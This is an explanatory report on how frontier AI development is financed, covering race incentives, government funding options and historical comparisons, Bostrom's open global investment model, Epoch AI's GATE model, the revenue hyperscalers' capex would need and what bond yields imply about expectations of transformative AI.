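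The public evidence suggests that fear of rivals plays a limited role in capex. Customer growth explains much of the increase, and companies sometimes hold back when their rivals don't. But executives openly say they fear being late, and investors react to one company's budget as though the others will have to respond. Nobody has yet separated the two causes well enough to say how much of the spending comes from fear of rivals.

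### Does the prize go to one winner?

A firm's incentive to race depends on how much more the winner receives than the losers, as well as on the size of the prize. In the four-firm race above, where firms pay their costs up front, the winner receives $100 billion and the losers nothing, so each firm spends $7.7 billion. If each loser instead received $50 billion when the winner succeeded, each firm would spend about $4.9 billion, and the first success would take 4.0 years on average instead of 3.2.

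Gan's results are even more sensitive to this gap. If a month's head start counts for half as much, the research share falls from 50% to 8% and the takeoff lasts 29 months. If it counts for twice as much, labs reach the 95% limit. Cutting the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter also lowers the research share to about 8%.

So far, several firms have shared the rewards. Anthropic and OpenAI both have billions of dollars in quarterly revenue, and customers can switch between their models or use both. All the big cloud companies are growing quickly. Open-weight models catch up within months, so a lab that finishes first may not keep its advantage long enough to take the whole market. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, assumes a "winner-take-most" market, in which the leader gets a disproportionate share but others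 still earn something. In that model, too, competition leads firms to commit too much capital.

The very high valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI don't show whether investors expect the two to share the market or one to take the whole market. Investors who expect a single winner might still value both at more than $1 trillion because they don't know which one will win.

In the patent-race models the first success ends the race, but in AI the competitors keep going, so the leader's advantage lasts only if it stays ahead of them. General AI could keep its developer ahead if it helped the developer improve it faster than competitors could copy it, and Tan assumes something close to this. Zuckerberg's comparison also depends on whether the leader can stay ahead. A two-year delay could plausibly cost Meta $800 billion if the first company to build superintelligence kept its lead, but that figure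 would be hard to justify if several companies could sell similar systems a few months later.

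## Would governments pay if private investors would not?

If private investors stop paying for larger training runs, governments won't necessarily want to pay instead. In the RAND framework mentioned earlier, Parker and colleagues sort possible futures by who pays for training. People who favour government funding expect enormous gains in productivity and well-being, and an advantage for whoever is first.

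The simplest version of the problem has two questions, whether private investors would pay and whether governments would.

| | Governments would pay | Governments wouldn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors would pay | Firms lead, with public money on top | Firms pay alone |
| Private investors wouldn't pay | A national or international project | Progress slows to what better chips and methods allow |

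Private investors now pay for nearly all work on general AI, and governments add small sums. If investors withdrew, a government's response would depend on why they left. If larger models had stopped improving, taxpayers would have no better reason to fund them than shareholders did. A government would have a much stronger case for paying if the technology still worked but competitors were copying it and taking the profits, or if a financial crash had cut off credit.

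### What a state gains that a firm doesn't

Arrow's argument that firms spend too little on research is also an argument for public funding. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* applies it to early-stage AI research, where the public often benefits far more than the firm that pays for the work.

A government can collect part of the gain that the firm misses, because it taxes the whole economy. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and adds $1 trillion to American output, both in today's money. A developer that kept 5% of the gain would receive $50 billion, which is less than the cost, so it would not invest. The federal government collects about 17% of national income in tax, so it would recover about $170 billion without owning a stake in the project.

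This reasoning is weaker when other countries can copy the result. The US government can't tax output in Germany or India, and each government would prefer that another one paid for the research. Copying then discourages governments from investing, as it does firms, which is one argument for sharing the cost internationally.

Governments also have security reasons to fund AI. A state might want AI to defend networks or plan military operations even if it could never sell the results, and it might pay just to stop a rival from developing it first.

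Governments can also borrow more cheaply than companies. The best-protected lenders in Anthropic's chip deal receive one percentage point more than US government bonds pay. On a $38 billion data centre, one point comes to $380 million a year, or about 4% of the site's full annual cost. The saving would be larger for a lab that had to pay 8.5%. But lenders accept a low rate from the government because it can raise taxes if a project fails. Taxpayers take on the risk that lenders would otherwise charge for, so most of the saving isn't a real gain to society.

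### Why a government might refuse

The most obvious obstacle is the budget. American AI investment, at about $600 billion a year, equals roughly a third of what Congress appropriates annually. A government replacing even half of it would have to raise taxes, cut other programmes or borrow much more.

Government budgets also change slowly. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose almost fivefold in the first six months of 2026, while Congress normally decides spending once a year and often finishes late. A public agency that had to run a competition for each large order of chips would struggle to buy at that pace.

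Voters may also object, particularly if they expect AI to take their jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns Congress that concentrated investment, including by governments, could draw capital away from other sectors, and that society as a whole could bear some of the cost of a crash. These objections would be strongest if a government were asked to replace private investors after a crash.

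A government may be able to get the technology without paying to develop it. Bostrom (2025) points out that American defence companies are mostly private, yet the US government controls much of what they do through purchasing, security clearances and export rules. It can also use the Defense Production Act to make a company put government orders first. As long as private investors are paying, public money may add little, since a $10 billion grant for a data centre that a company would have built anyway does not make general AI arrive sooner.

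### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The United States has twice paid for a huge technical project that no company would have funded. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo put people on the Moon. Each took about 0.4% of national output at its peak.

| | Year | Cost in that year | American GDP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 1944 | $0.94 billion | $224 billion | 0.4% |
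| Apollo at its peak | 1966 | $3.0 billion | $813 billion | 0.4% |
| AI investment in the United States | 2026 | about $600 billion | about $32 trillion | 1.9% |
| Research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic | 2026 | about $53 billion | about $32 trillion | 0.2% |

The Congressional Research Service reports the $600 billion as a projection. By this measure, private investors are already spending a share of output more than four times as large as the government spent on either project. *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, attributes the difference to the lack of immediate commercial uses for nuclear weapons and space flight. AI has paying customers, so capital markets fund it on a scale that once required a government.

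But much of the $600 billion has little to do with developing general AI, so research compute at the two leading labs is a better comparison for a project with a single goal. That comes to the $53 billion in the table if OpenAI spends the $50 billion on compute that Brockman described, Anthropic's fourth-quarter bill matches its third, and two-thirds of the total goes to research. The figure excludes Google, Meta and xAI, and all salaries. Even so, a government willing to repeat the effort of 1944 or 1966 could probably spend more than the two labs do on research compute. At today's output, 0.4% would be about $130 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic raised by selling shares in November.

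The historical comparison is much stronger evidence that a government could pay for one or two more generations of models than that it could keep up with compute growing fourfold every year.

Some forecasters think the US government might lead such a project. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, published by the think tank IAPS, six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered the first AI system that makes AI research ten times as fast. If someone in the United States builds one by 2035, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. They thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%, and a government laboratory or a nationalised company at 4% each.

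This was a three-hour workshop, and the full report gives a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The report defines "government-led" by control, meaning that the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model, so private investors could still supply most of the money.

### What governments pay for now

The simplest way for governments to support AI companies is to buy from them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic now earns nearly $200 million a day from all its customers. Government orders would have to be many times larger to replace private demand, and they can stop suddenly, as Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration shows.

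Tax relief is worth more to large companies. Since 2025, American firms have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profit immediately. A company taxed at 21% that buys the $30 billion of computing hardware in a one-gigawatt site saves $6.3 billion in tax straight away, instead of $1.26 billion a year for five years. At a discount rate of 8%, getting the money early is worth about $0.9 billion, or 3% of the hardware's price. Unlike a hyperscaler with large profits, a lab that is losing money can't use the deduction straight away.

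OpenAI asked for something much bigger in October 2025, when it urged the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. If the credit covered an entire $38 billion site, taxpayers would contribute $13.3 billion.

#### The dispute over a federal backstop

A loan guarantee costs the government nothing at first, which makes it politically attractive. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal backstop could make it cheaper to finance chips. After widespread criticism, she said OpenAI wasn't seeking one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout for AI and said that if one leading American lab failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed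 them for American chip factories.

Sacks's argument works if a single lab fails through its own mistakes. It applies much less to a crash that cuts off credit to all the labs, which is when a government would be under the most pressure to help.

Private companies have since supplied guarantees of the kind Friar described. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Who Owns the Foundation?* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of financing for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI would lease. If a government guaranteed that debt instead, and the debt had a 2.5% chance of default each year with half the money recoverable, the expected cost would be about $3.1 billion a year. The government would lose nothing in most years but $125 billion in a default, which would probably come when a slump in AI had also reduced tax revenue.

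#### Shares in the labs

The American government has recently become a shareholder in several companies. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company* explains that the money came from subsidies Congress had already set aside for chip manufacturing and related programmes, so the government in effect turned a grant into an investment. The Pentagon had also put $400 million into the rare-earth mining company MP Materials, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

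OpenAI's proposal works in the opposite direction. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the company discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at the time, and suggested that other leading labs do the same. The shares would go into a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. The plan would share the gains from AI with the public, but it wouldn't bring OpenAI any new money. Existing shareholders would pay for it by owning less of the company, perhaps in the hope of an easier relationship with regulators.

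A Senate bill, S. 4825, goes much further. It would make certain AI companies give half their equity to a public fund, which would also get voting rights and seats on their boards. The prospect of such a law can discourage private investment before anyone votes on it. An investor who thought the law had a 10% chance of passing would expect to lose 5% of the value of any shares it covered.

President Trump said in October 2026 that the US "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same interview, he firmly rejected nationalising the leading labs (TGCOM24, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*). Critics object that the government would be regulating companies it partly owned (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). It could then lose money by delaying an unsafe model.

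#### Sovereign wealth funds

Some governments already put money into AI through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, often from oil or gas. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, was one of the four original equity investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. Qatar's fund bought shares in Anthropic in 2025, and Gulf investors also took part in OpenAI's latest share sale. Britain has launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies, but that is less than 2% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data-centre site.

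A Gulf wealth fund with $1 trillion could pay for OpenAI's compute for a year by investing 5% of its money. It can also wait longer than most investors, because nobody can suddenly withdraw their savings from it. But a wealth fund normally wants a return, so it may lose interest for the same reasons as private investors. It is more likely to stay if its government also wants something from the deal, such as access to chips or data centres on its territory.

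#### Public computers

Governments can also build computing capacity themselves. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes many countries moving to provide cloud computing, data and even advanced models as public infrastructure. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip does the work of two and a half H100s, Solstice would have about 15% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

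The supercomputing specialist Lockwood argues that the public sector can't build its own version of what the AI industry has achieved, and that more money wouldn't solve its shortage of skilled people. Solstice, for example, depends on Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies trail the leaders by 6 to 12 months. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The whole fund would cover less than two-thirds of the cost of a single one-gigawatt site. Public spending on this scale can help universities and smaller companies, but it couldn't replace what the frontier labs spend.

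### Who pays for Chinese labs?

Private money plays a large part in funding AI even in China, which might seem the best example of a state paying for it. Some of that money comes from parent companies. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its own large model, LongCat-2.0, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba develops its own models and also backs Moonshot.

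Other labs have raised money on the stock market despite heavy losses. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million) in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan ($105 million), as Fortune (2026) reports, yet by April its shares had risen more than 570% from their listing price. At times investors valued the company at over $127 billion, and selling new shares worth 5% of that would have covered more than nine years of losses at the 2025 rate. But the opportunity can disappear quickly. Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

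AI sales fund less spending in China than in America. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If that ratio held in the third quarter, the six firms together took in about $2.7 billion, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic alone spent on compute.

Epoch AI identifies five sources of this revenue:

- consumer apps;
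- access to models for other developers;
- systems for businesses and government bodies;
- licensing fees;
- extra sales of cloud computing and advertising.

The Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* describes developers earning money through cloud platforms, project contracts and computing use instead of subscriptions. Income from computing use helps explain why a Chinese company may give a model away. Alibaba, for example, can profit from a free model if customers run it on Alibaba's servers. A lab without a cloud business has no such income. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, calls the industry's profitability weak because its open models rely largely on future revenue. Several start-ups have already stopped trying to build foundation models, according to Caixin Global (2025).

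A study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that 71% of Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture capital had received the government money first. Private investors may have treated the government money as a sign of official approval. But the state may also have picked companies that private investors would have backed anyway, and the study's sample leaves out firms that never attracted private money.

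The Chinese state probably matters more as a signal, a customer and a protector than as a direct funder of frontier training. Private AI investment in 2024 was $9.3 billion in China and $109.1 billion in the United States, according to GIS Reports. The state fund of about $8 billion mentioned earlier is large relative to private investment in China, but it would pay for less than three months of Anthropic's compute.

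### When does a state do best by accelerating?

Fear of a rival could make a government pay even when it expects no profit. In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this rivalry as a game between two countries, such as the United States and China. Each country chooses to develop general AI at a normal or accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one succeeds.

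- A is the value of being first, and B is the value of being second.
- x is the chance that a country at the normal pace wins against one that accelerates. It is below 50%.
- c is the harm that both countries suffer if either accelerates, for instance from an AI system that nobody can control.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. Accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does when:

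(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is a country's average gain from accelerating when its rival doesn't. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and x is 30%, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two invented levels of harm.

| | Harm of 10 | Harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
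| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If the harm is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 30, neither wants to accelerate alone, and both can safely stay at the normal pace if each trusts the other to. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, however great the harm, because it will suffer that harm either way.

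Acceleration costs no money in this model, because countries speed up by moving resources away from safety. Adding a price shows how much fear of a rival could affect public funding. In the example with a harm of 10, a country would pay up to 6 to accelerate if its rival stayed at the normal pace, but up to 16 if its rival accelerated. Evidence that Beijing was paying for a crash programme could therefore persuade Washington to fund one it would otherwise have refused, and vice versa.

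#### Restraint over several rounds

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one develops general AI. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. If the two paces bring equal income in the meantime, the threat works when:

chance that general AI arrives before the rival notices × 16 < harm

With a harm of 10, that chance has to stay below 62.5%. If general AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a country that could accelerate secretly for four years would do better to keep the agreement, but one that could do so for five years would do better to cheat. Restraint therefore gets harder as general AI gets closer, though it helps if each side can inspect the other.

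The model leaves out several things that would weaken the race. One, which Abraham and colleagues note, is that the second country might benefit from the first one's work. This fits the evidence that open-weight models catch up within a few months. If being second were worth 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall from 16 to 4. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree about the danger. A government that thought the harm was small would accelerate even if its rival was ready to hold back.

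### Letting the whole world invest

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a way to pay for general AI without a government project. One or more companies would develop it under government rules, and almost anyone in the world could buy their shares, including foreign governments and citizens of rival countries. In one version, a single American company leads, and no foreign country may own more than, say, 20% of it. Different classes of shares could carry different voting rights, so that investors entitled to a large part of the profits wouldn't automatically gain control.

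The host government would also promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. This matters because investors discount profits they might not be allowed to keep. A payment of $100 billion due in ten years is worth about $39 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. If investors also see a 3% chance each year that the government will take the company, the payment is worth only about $28 billion.

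A promise from one government may not bind the next, so Bostrom suggests ways to make seizure harder. The company could put data centres in several countries, or set its American data centres to stop unless enough foreign governments regularly sent an approval code. Bostrom expects wide ownership to help too, since politicians and business leaders who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

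Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than an American Manhattan Project for AI, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. An international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would include more countries, but it would need huge public budgets and would have trouble keeping secrets. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that member governments owned in proportion to their investment and use, is closer to Bostrom's model, but private individuals couldn't invest in it.

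Bostrom noted in 2025 that few private investors could supply hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies usually reach more investors by listing on a stock market, and Anthropic's share sale in November moved the industry further in this direction.

#### The main objections

The proposal would protect enormous gains for founders and early investors, and critics say some of these people made the world less safe by starting the race. Higher taxes on very large gains would address part of this complaint, and they are compatible with the model if they stop short of confiscation. Wealthier people would also own more, so people in poor countries would have very little say. Bostrom accepts this but thinks most realistic alternatives would give them even less.

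No American president is likely to accept a system that lets foreign governments switch off American data centres, and some of the other protections could create new dangers. A strong promise not to interfere with the company could make it harder to stop an unsafe project. Bostrom would let the government block dangerous models and even halt development, but shareholders around the world would then have a financial reason to oppose such steps. More investors could also bring in more money and speed up the race.

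Rival states might not be satisfied with shares. If Washington restricted exports of the most powerful systems, a Chinese fund with 20% of the company would receive dividends but not the technology. Bostrom concedes that China would probably keep its own projects, and claims only that part-ownership might make them somewhat less urgent.

Bostrom lists avoiding the need for massive government funding among the model's advantages, but this holds only while private investors expect a good return. Selling shares to more people can help a lab that has exhausted its usual sources of capital, and protection from seizure can make those shares worth more. Neither helps if competitors will copy the lab's AI system before it has earned back its cost, because investors anywhere would lose money on it. Somebody would then have to pay without expecting a profit, and only governments could do that on the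 scale required.

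## Are investors spending too little or too much?

Companies now invest close to $1 trillion a year in AI. Epoch AI has published a model in which the best amount to invest in 2025 was $25 trillion, while many shareholders fear that revenue from customers will never cover what companies already spend. Both views could be right, because the people who fund AI receive only part of its benefits and suffer only part of any harm.

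### The case for spending much more

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, simulates how investment in AI would change the world economy. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop with three steps:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. The result is effective compute, which is compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If chips do twice as much per dollar and algorithms need half the computation, effective compute costs a quarter as much.
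2. Effective compute automates work. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of task, and more compute for running the models supplies more "digital workers" to do them.
3. Digital workers, people and ordinary equipment together produce output. People consume some of it, and the rest pays for more investment.

In the second step, each tenfold increase in training compute lets AI do the same additional share of the world's tasks, until it can do all of them. For example, if AI could already do 10% of tasks and needed six more tenfold increases (an invented number) to do them all, each would add 15 percentage points.

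Epoch AI's *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025) models an imaginary planner who decides how much the world invests, aiming to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends about 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI itself considers unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives a higher figure for 2025 of $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

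Potlogea and Ho trace the result largely to the value of human work. Employers around the world pay workers about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much each year, the world should be willing to pay almost $50 trillion to have it one year sooner. But a developer that could keep only 5% of the gain would pay at most $2.5 trillion.

Epoch AI added optional settings to GATE that make the planner more like a real investor. One makes research on chips and algorithms look much less productive, to represent benefits that leak to competitors, but it barely changes spending in 2025. Another sets a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. With both on, the planner still spends about 15% of world output. However, the first setting applies only to research, so the planner still collects the full value of the chips it buys and the models it trains. GATE therefore leaves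 out much of the copying that worries real investors.

#### Criticisms of GATE

GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, object that nothing in particular justifies the shape of the curve that links compute to automation. They also criticise the use of a single number for how easily one task can substitute for another, as though trimming hedges and driving buses were related in the same way as any other two tasks. They put the chance of the model's default forecast for 2027, 23% growth in world output, at around one in a thousand, partly because housing, mining and clinical trials can't speed up so quickly. (That forecast also assumes the planner's enormous spending, so slower growth in 2027 wouldn't by itself refute the model.)

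Golub, who reviewed the GATE model for Epoch AI, argues that the ways people and AI complement each other will change as AI improves, but the model keeps them fixed. Epoch AI acknowledges further problems. The model assumes software can replace manual workers without robots, and it ignores possible shortages of training data. Other omissions make its predictions too conservative. It leaves out AI's effect on science and technology outside AI, and it can't represent AI that rapidly improves its own software without more chips.

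GATE makes a good case that if more compute will automate all work, the world spends far too little on AI. It assumes that more compute will do this, so it offers no evidence for that claim.

### What would customers have to pay?

The case that companies spend too much starts from what their equipment has to earn. Suppose they buy $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years and is then worthless, and their investors want a return of 10% a year. The equipment must earn the following amount each year, after running costs:

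required income = $1 trillion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $264 billion

Just getting the money back would take $200 billion a year, so the return accounts for only $64 billion. Higher interest rates therefore change the total fairly little. If investors wanted 11%, the equipment would have to earn about $7 billion more a year.

If companies spend $1 trillion on equipment every year, they will eventually have five years' purchases in use at once. Those purchases must together earn about $1.3 trillion a year. This total depends little on how long the equipment lasts.

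| Life of equipment | Yearly income needed per $1 trillion | Purchases in use at once | Total needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion | 3 | $1.2 trillion |
| 5 years | $264 billion | 5 | $1.3 trillion |
| 7 years | $205 billion | 7 | $1.4 trillion |

Longer-lived equipment makes each purchase easier to repay, but more of it is in use, and investors wait longer for their money.

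Some forecasters expect spending on this scale. ICICI Bank projects that the five hyperscalers will spend about $5.4 trillion on capex from 2026 to 2030, with more than $1 trillion in every year from 2027 (NDTV Profit, 2026). If all of it went on equipment that lasted five years, that equipment would have to earn about $1.4 trillion a year. This figure is somewhat too high, because buildings last longer and some of the spending is unrelated to AI.

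#### How much do customers pay now?

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion. At that rate they would take in about $108 billion a year, roughly a twelfth of $1.3 trillion, and they must also pay staff and other costs from it. Their sales are still growing. The Paypers (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and should reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

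Adding the cloud companies' revenue would count some of this money twice. If a business pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 for computing, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, but the customer has spent only $100. Some cloud revenue also comes from investors rather than AI's customers. OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, so its investors in effect pay part of its cloud bills.

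We can also avoid double counting by leaving out the labs and looking only at the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, which already includes what the labs pay them. In the first nine months of 2026 it was about $122 billion higher than a year earlier, equivalent to about $163 billion over a full year. In the same months of 2025 the hyperscalers were investing at a rate of about $370 billion a year, which would have to earn about $98 billion a year to pay for itself. The 2025 equipment therefore seems to be earning enough if AI accounts for at least 60% of the extra cash. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, because advertising and ordinary cloud services have grown too.

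The test is about to get harder because, at the pace of the first nine months, the equipment bought in 2026 must add another $196 billion a year. Purchases of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to add $264 billion a year on top of that.

The labs' customers don't have to provide all of this income, since the frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If those customers had to cover half of the $1.3 trillion, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would have to grow about sixfold, or 44% a year for five years, before counting the labs' other costs. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 44% in the third quarter alone. The full $1.3 trillion is about 3% of the $40 trillion of knowledge work that Anthropic regards as its potential market. Current spending could therefore pay off without anything like full automation, but only if revenue grows rapidly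 for several more years.

### Does the bond market expect transformative AI?

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, may indicate whether investors' expectations for automation are as optimistic as GATE's projections. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that these rates would be very high if markets expected transformative AI soon.

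People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. Fewer people then want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while rapid growth might make them more valuable.

A simple version of the theory assumes that doubling people's consumption halves the value they place on an extra dollar:

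real interest rate ≈ impatience + growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction

If impatience is 1% and growth is 2%, the real interest rate is about 3%. Chow and colleagues define beneficial transformative AI as technology that raises growth above 30% a year. If everyone were certain that consumption would start growing by 30% a year ten years from now, a 30-year bond would have to pay about 21% a year above inflation.

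Data from four countries with inflation-linked bonds show that higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth, and surveys covering 89 countries support the link. Long-term real rates were low when Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

Moderate interest rates are strong evidence against the near-certainty of transformative AI, but they are consistent with a substantial chance of it. Suppose there is a 26% chance that within 30 years AI causes either extinction or such abundance that money hardly matters. A 30-year bond would then be worth something to its owner in only 74% of cases, but this would raise its annual yield by just one percentage point.

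Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The effect on interest rates could depend on what people expect to buy. For example, people who expect AI to produce expensive life-extending treatments might save more to pay for them, which would push rates down.

#### What yields did in 2026

Real interest rates were high in 2026, though far below 21%. In March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By August it was around 3% (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026).

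Ordinary yields, which include compensation for inflation, also rose. The yield on 30-year US government bonds passed 5.44% in September, its highest since 2004 (Financial Express, *US 30-year Treasury yield hits 5.44%, highest since 2004*, 2026). It was still about 5.40% on 3 December (More, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*, 2026).

In May, *30-year US Treasury yield hits highest level in 19 years* (Towfighi, 2026) attributed the rise in yields largely to fears of inflation from the Iran war. But on 2 December the ten-year yield was 5.07% and the real yield was 2.91% (*U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, EconoTimes, 2026), so compensation for inflation made up about 2.2 points, less than half of the total.

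Heavy borrowing is a plausible reason for high real yields. The US government expected a deficit of about $1.9 trillion for the year. Large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Robertson also mentions strong economic growth, expected rate rises and the end of bond-buying by central banks.

ICICI Bank argues that AI companies now compete directly with the US government for long-term loans. It compares about $500 billion of AI debt with the government's $424 billion of net new 20- to 30-year debt. This probably overstates the competition, because only 23% of the hyperscalers' bonds count as very long-term. If that share applied to all AI debt, the comparable amount would be about $115 billion. Horwich (2026) adds in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that weaker housing investment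 is for now offsetting the effect of data centres on interest rates.

If AI borrowing caused some of the rise, companies evidently expect their data centres to be profitable. They could expect that without believing AI will transform the economy.

#### How yields react to AI news

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether bond investors respond to progress in AI. Its latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. US yields fell around these dates, although the simplest prediction is that they would rise. The fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

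In the simple theory, lower yields mean investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely, which would be a strange response to faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as that AI might move wealth to people who save more of it, or might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether the falls in yields show pessimism about growth.

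The size of the effect is uncertain too. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) points out that the estimates for releases in 2023 and 2024 add up to a 1.5 percentage point fall in yields, which seems too large. Yields rose around releases of open-weight models, so the total effect of AI news is probably smaller.

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses bond prices to estimate the real interest rate that investors expect in the long run. That rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, most of which remains unexplained.

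Bond investors seem to respond to AI news, but nobody has established why yields fall. The bond market provides little evidence that investors confidently expect full automation, and GATE's planner would spend much less without that expectation.

### How shareholders judged the spending

Analysts greatly underestimated how much companies would spend, and have since raised their forecasts for 2027 capex by 183%. Shareholders were less enthusiastic about the spending than the companies were. Alphabet's shares fell 7% after it raised its spending plan in July, and the analyst Suwat Sinsadok complained that investors had to "underwrite a spending program before its return is visible", according to Mint (2026).

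Companies that sell to the hyperscalers did much better. From January to August, five suppliers with high exposure to AI spending returned 100% on average, while the five hyperscalers lost 3.6%. Investors may have expected the spending to continue but thought suppliers would keep more of the profit. However, the investment bank Evercore ISI chose the five suppliers in a recent report, so the comparison may favour companies that had already done well.

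The fall in share prices that led companies to delay their listings in October was partly due to doubts that AI spending would pay off quickly enough, according to The Straits Times. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November, and Anthropic's valuation moved even more.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation of Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May | $965 billion | private funding round |
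| Early October | up to $2 trillion | prospective buyers' estimates |
| Late October | $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion | estimates after a company briefing |
| After 5 November | $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion | discussions before the share sale |
| 19 November, during trading | briefly above $2 trillion | highest price on the first day |
| 19 November, at the close | $1.3 trillion or $1.8 trillion | existing shares only, or including shares it may have to issue |

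The last row shows that a company's valuation can differ by half a trillion dollars depending on which shares people count, so part of the apparent swing may come from mixing the two methods. Small changes in expectations can also greatly change the value of a company whose profits lie mostly in the future. If investors want a 10% return and expect profits to grow 7% a year forever, a company is worth about 33 times next year's profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 6%, it is worth 25 times, a quarter less. The fall in October and November could therefore have happened without investors losing faith in AI.

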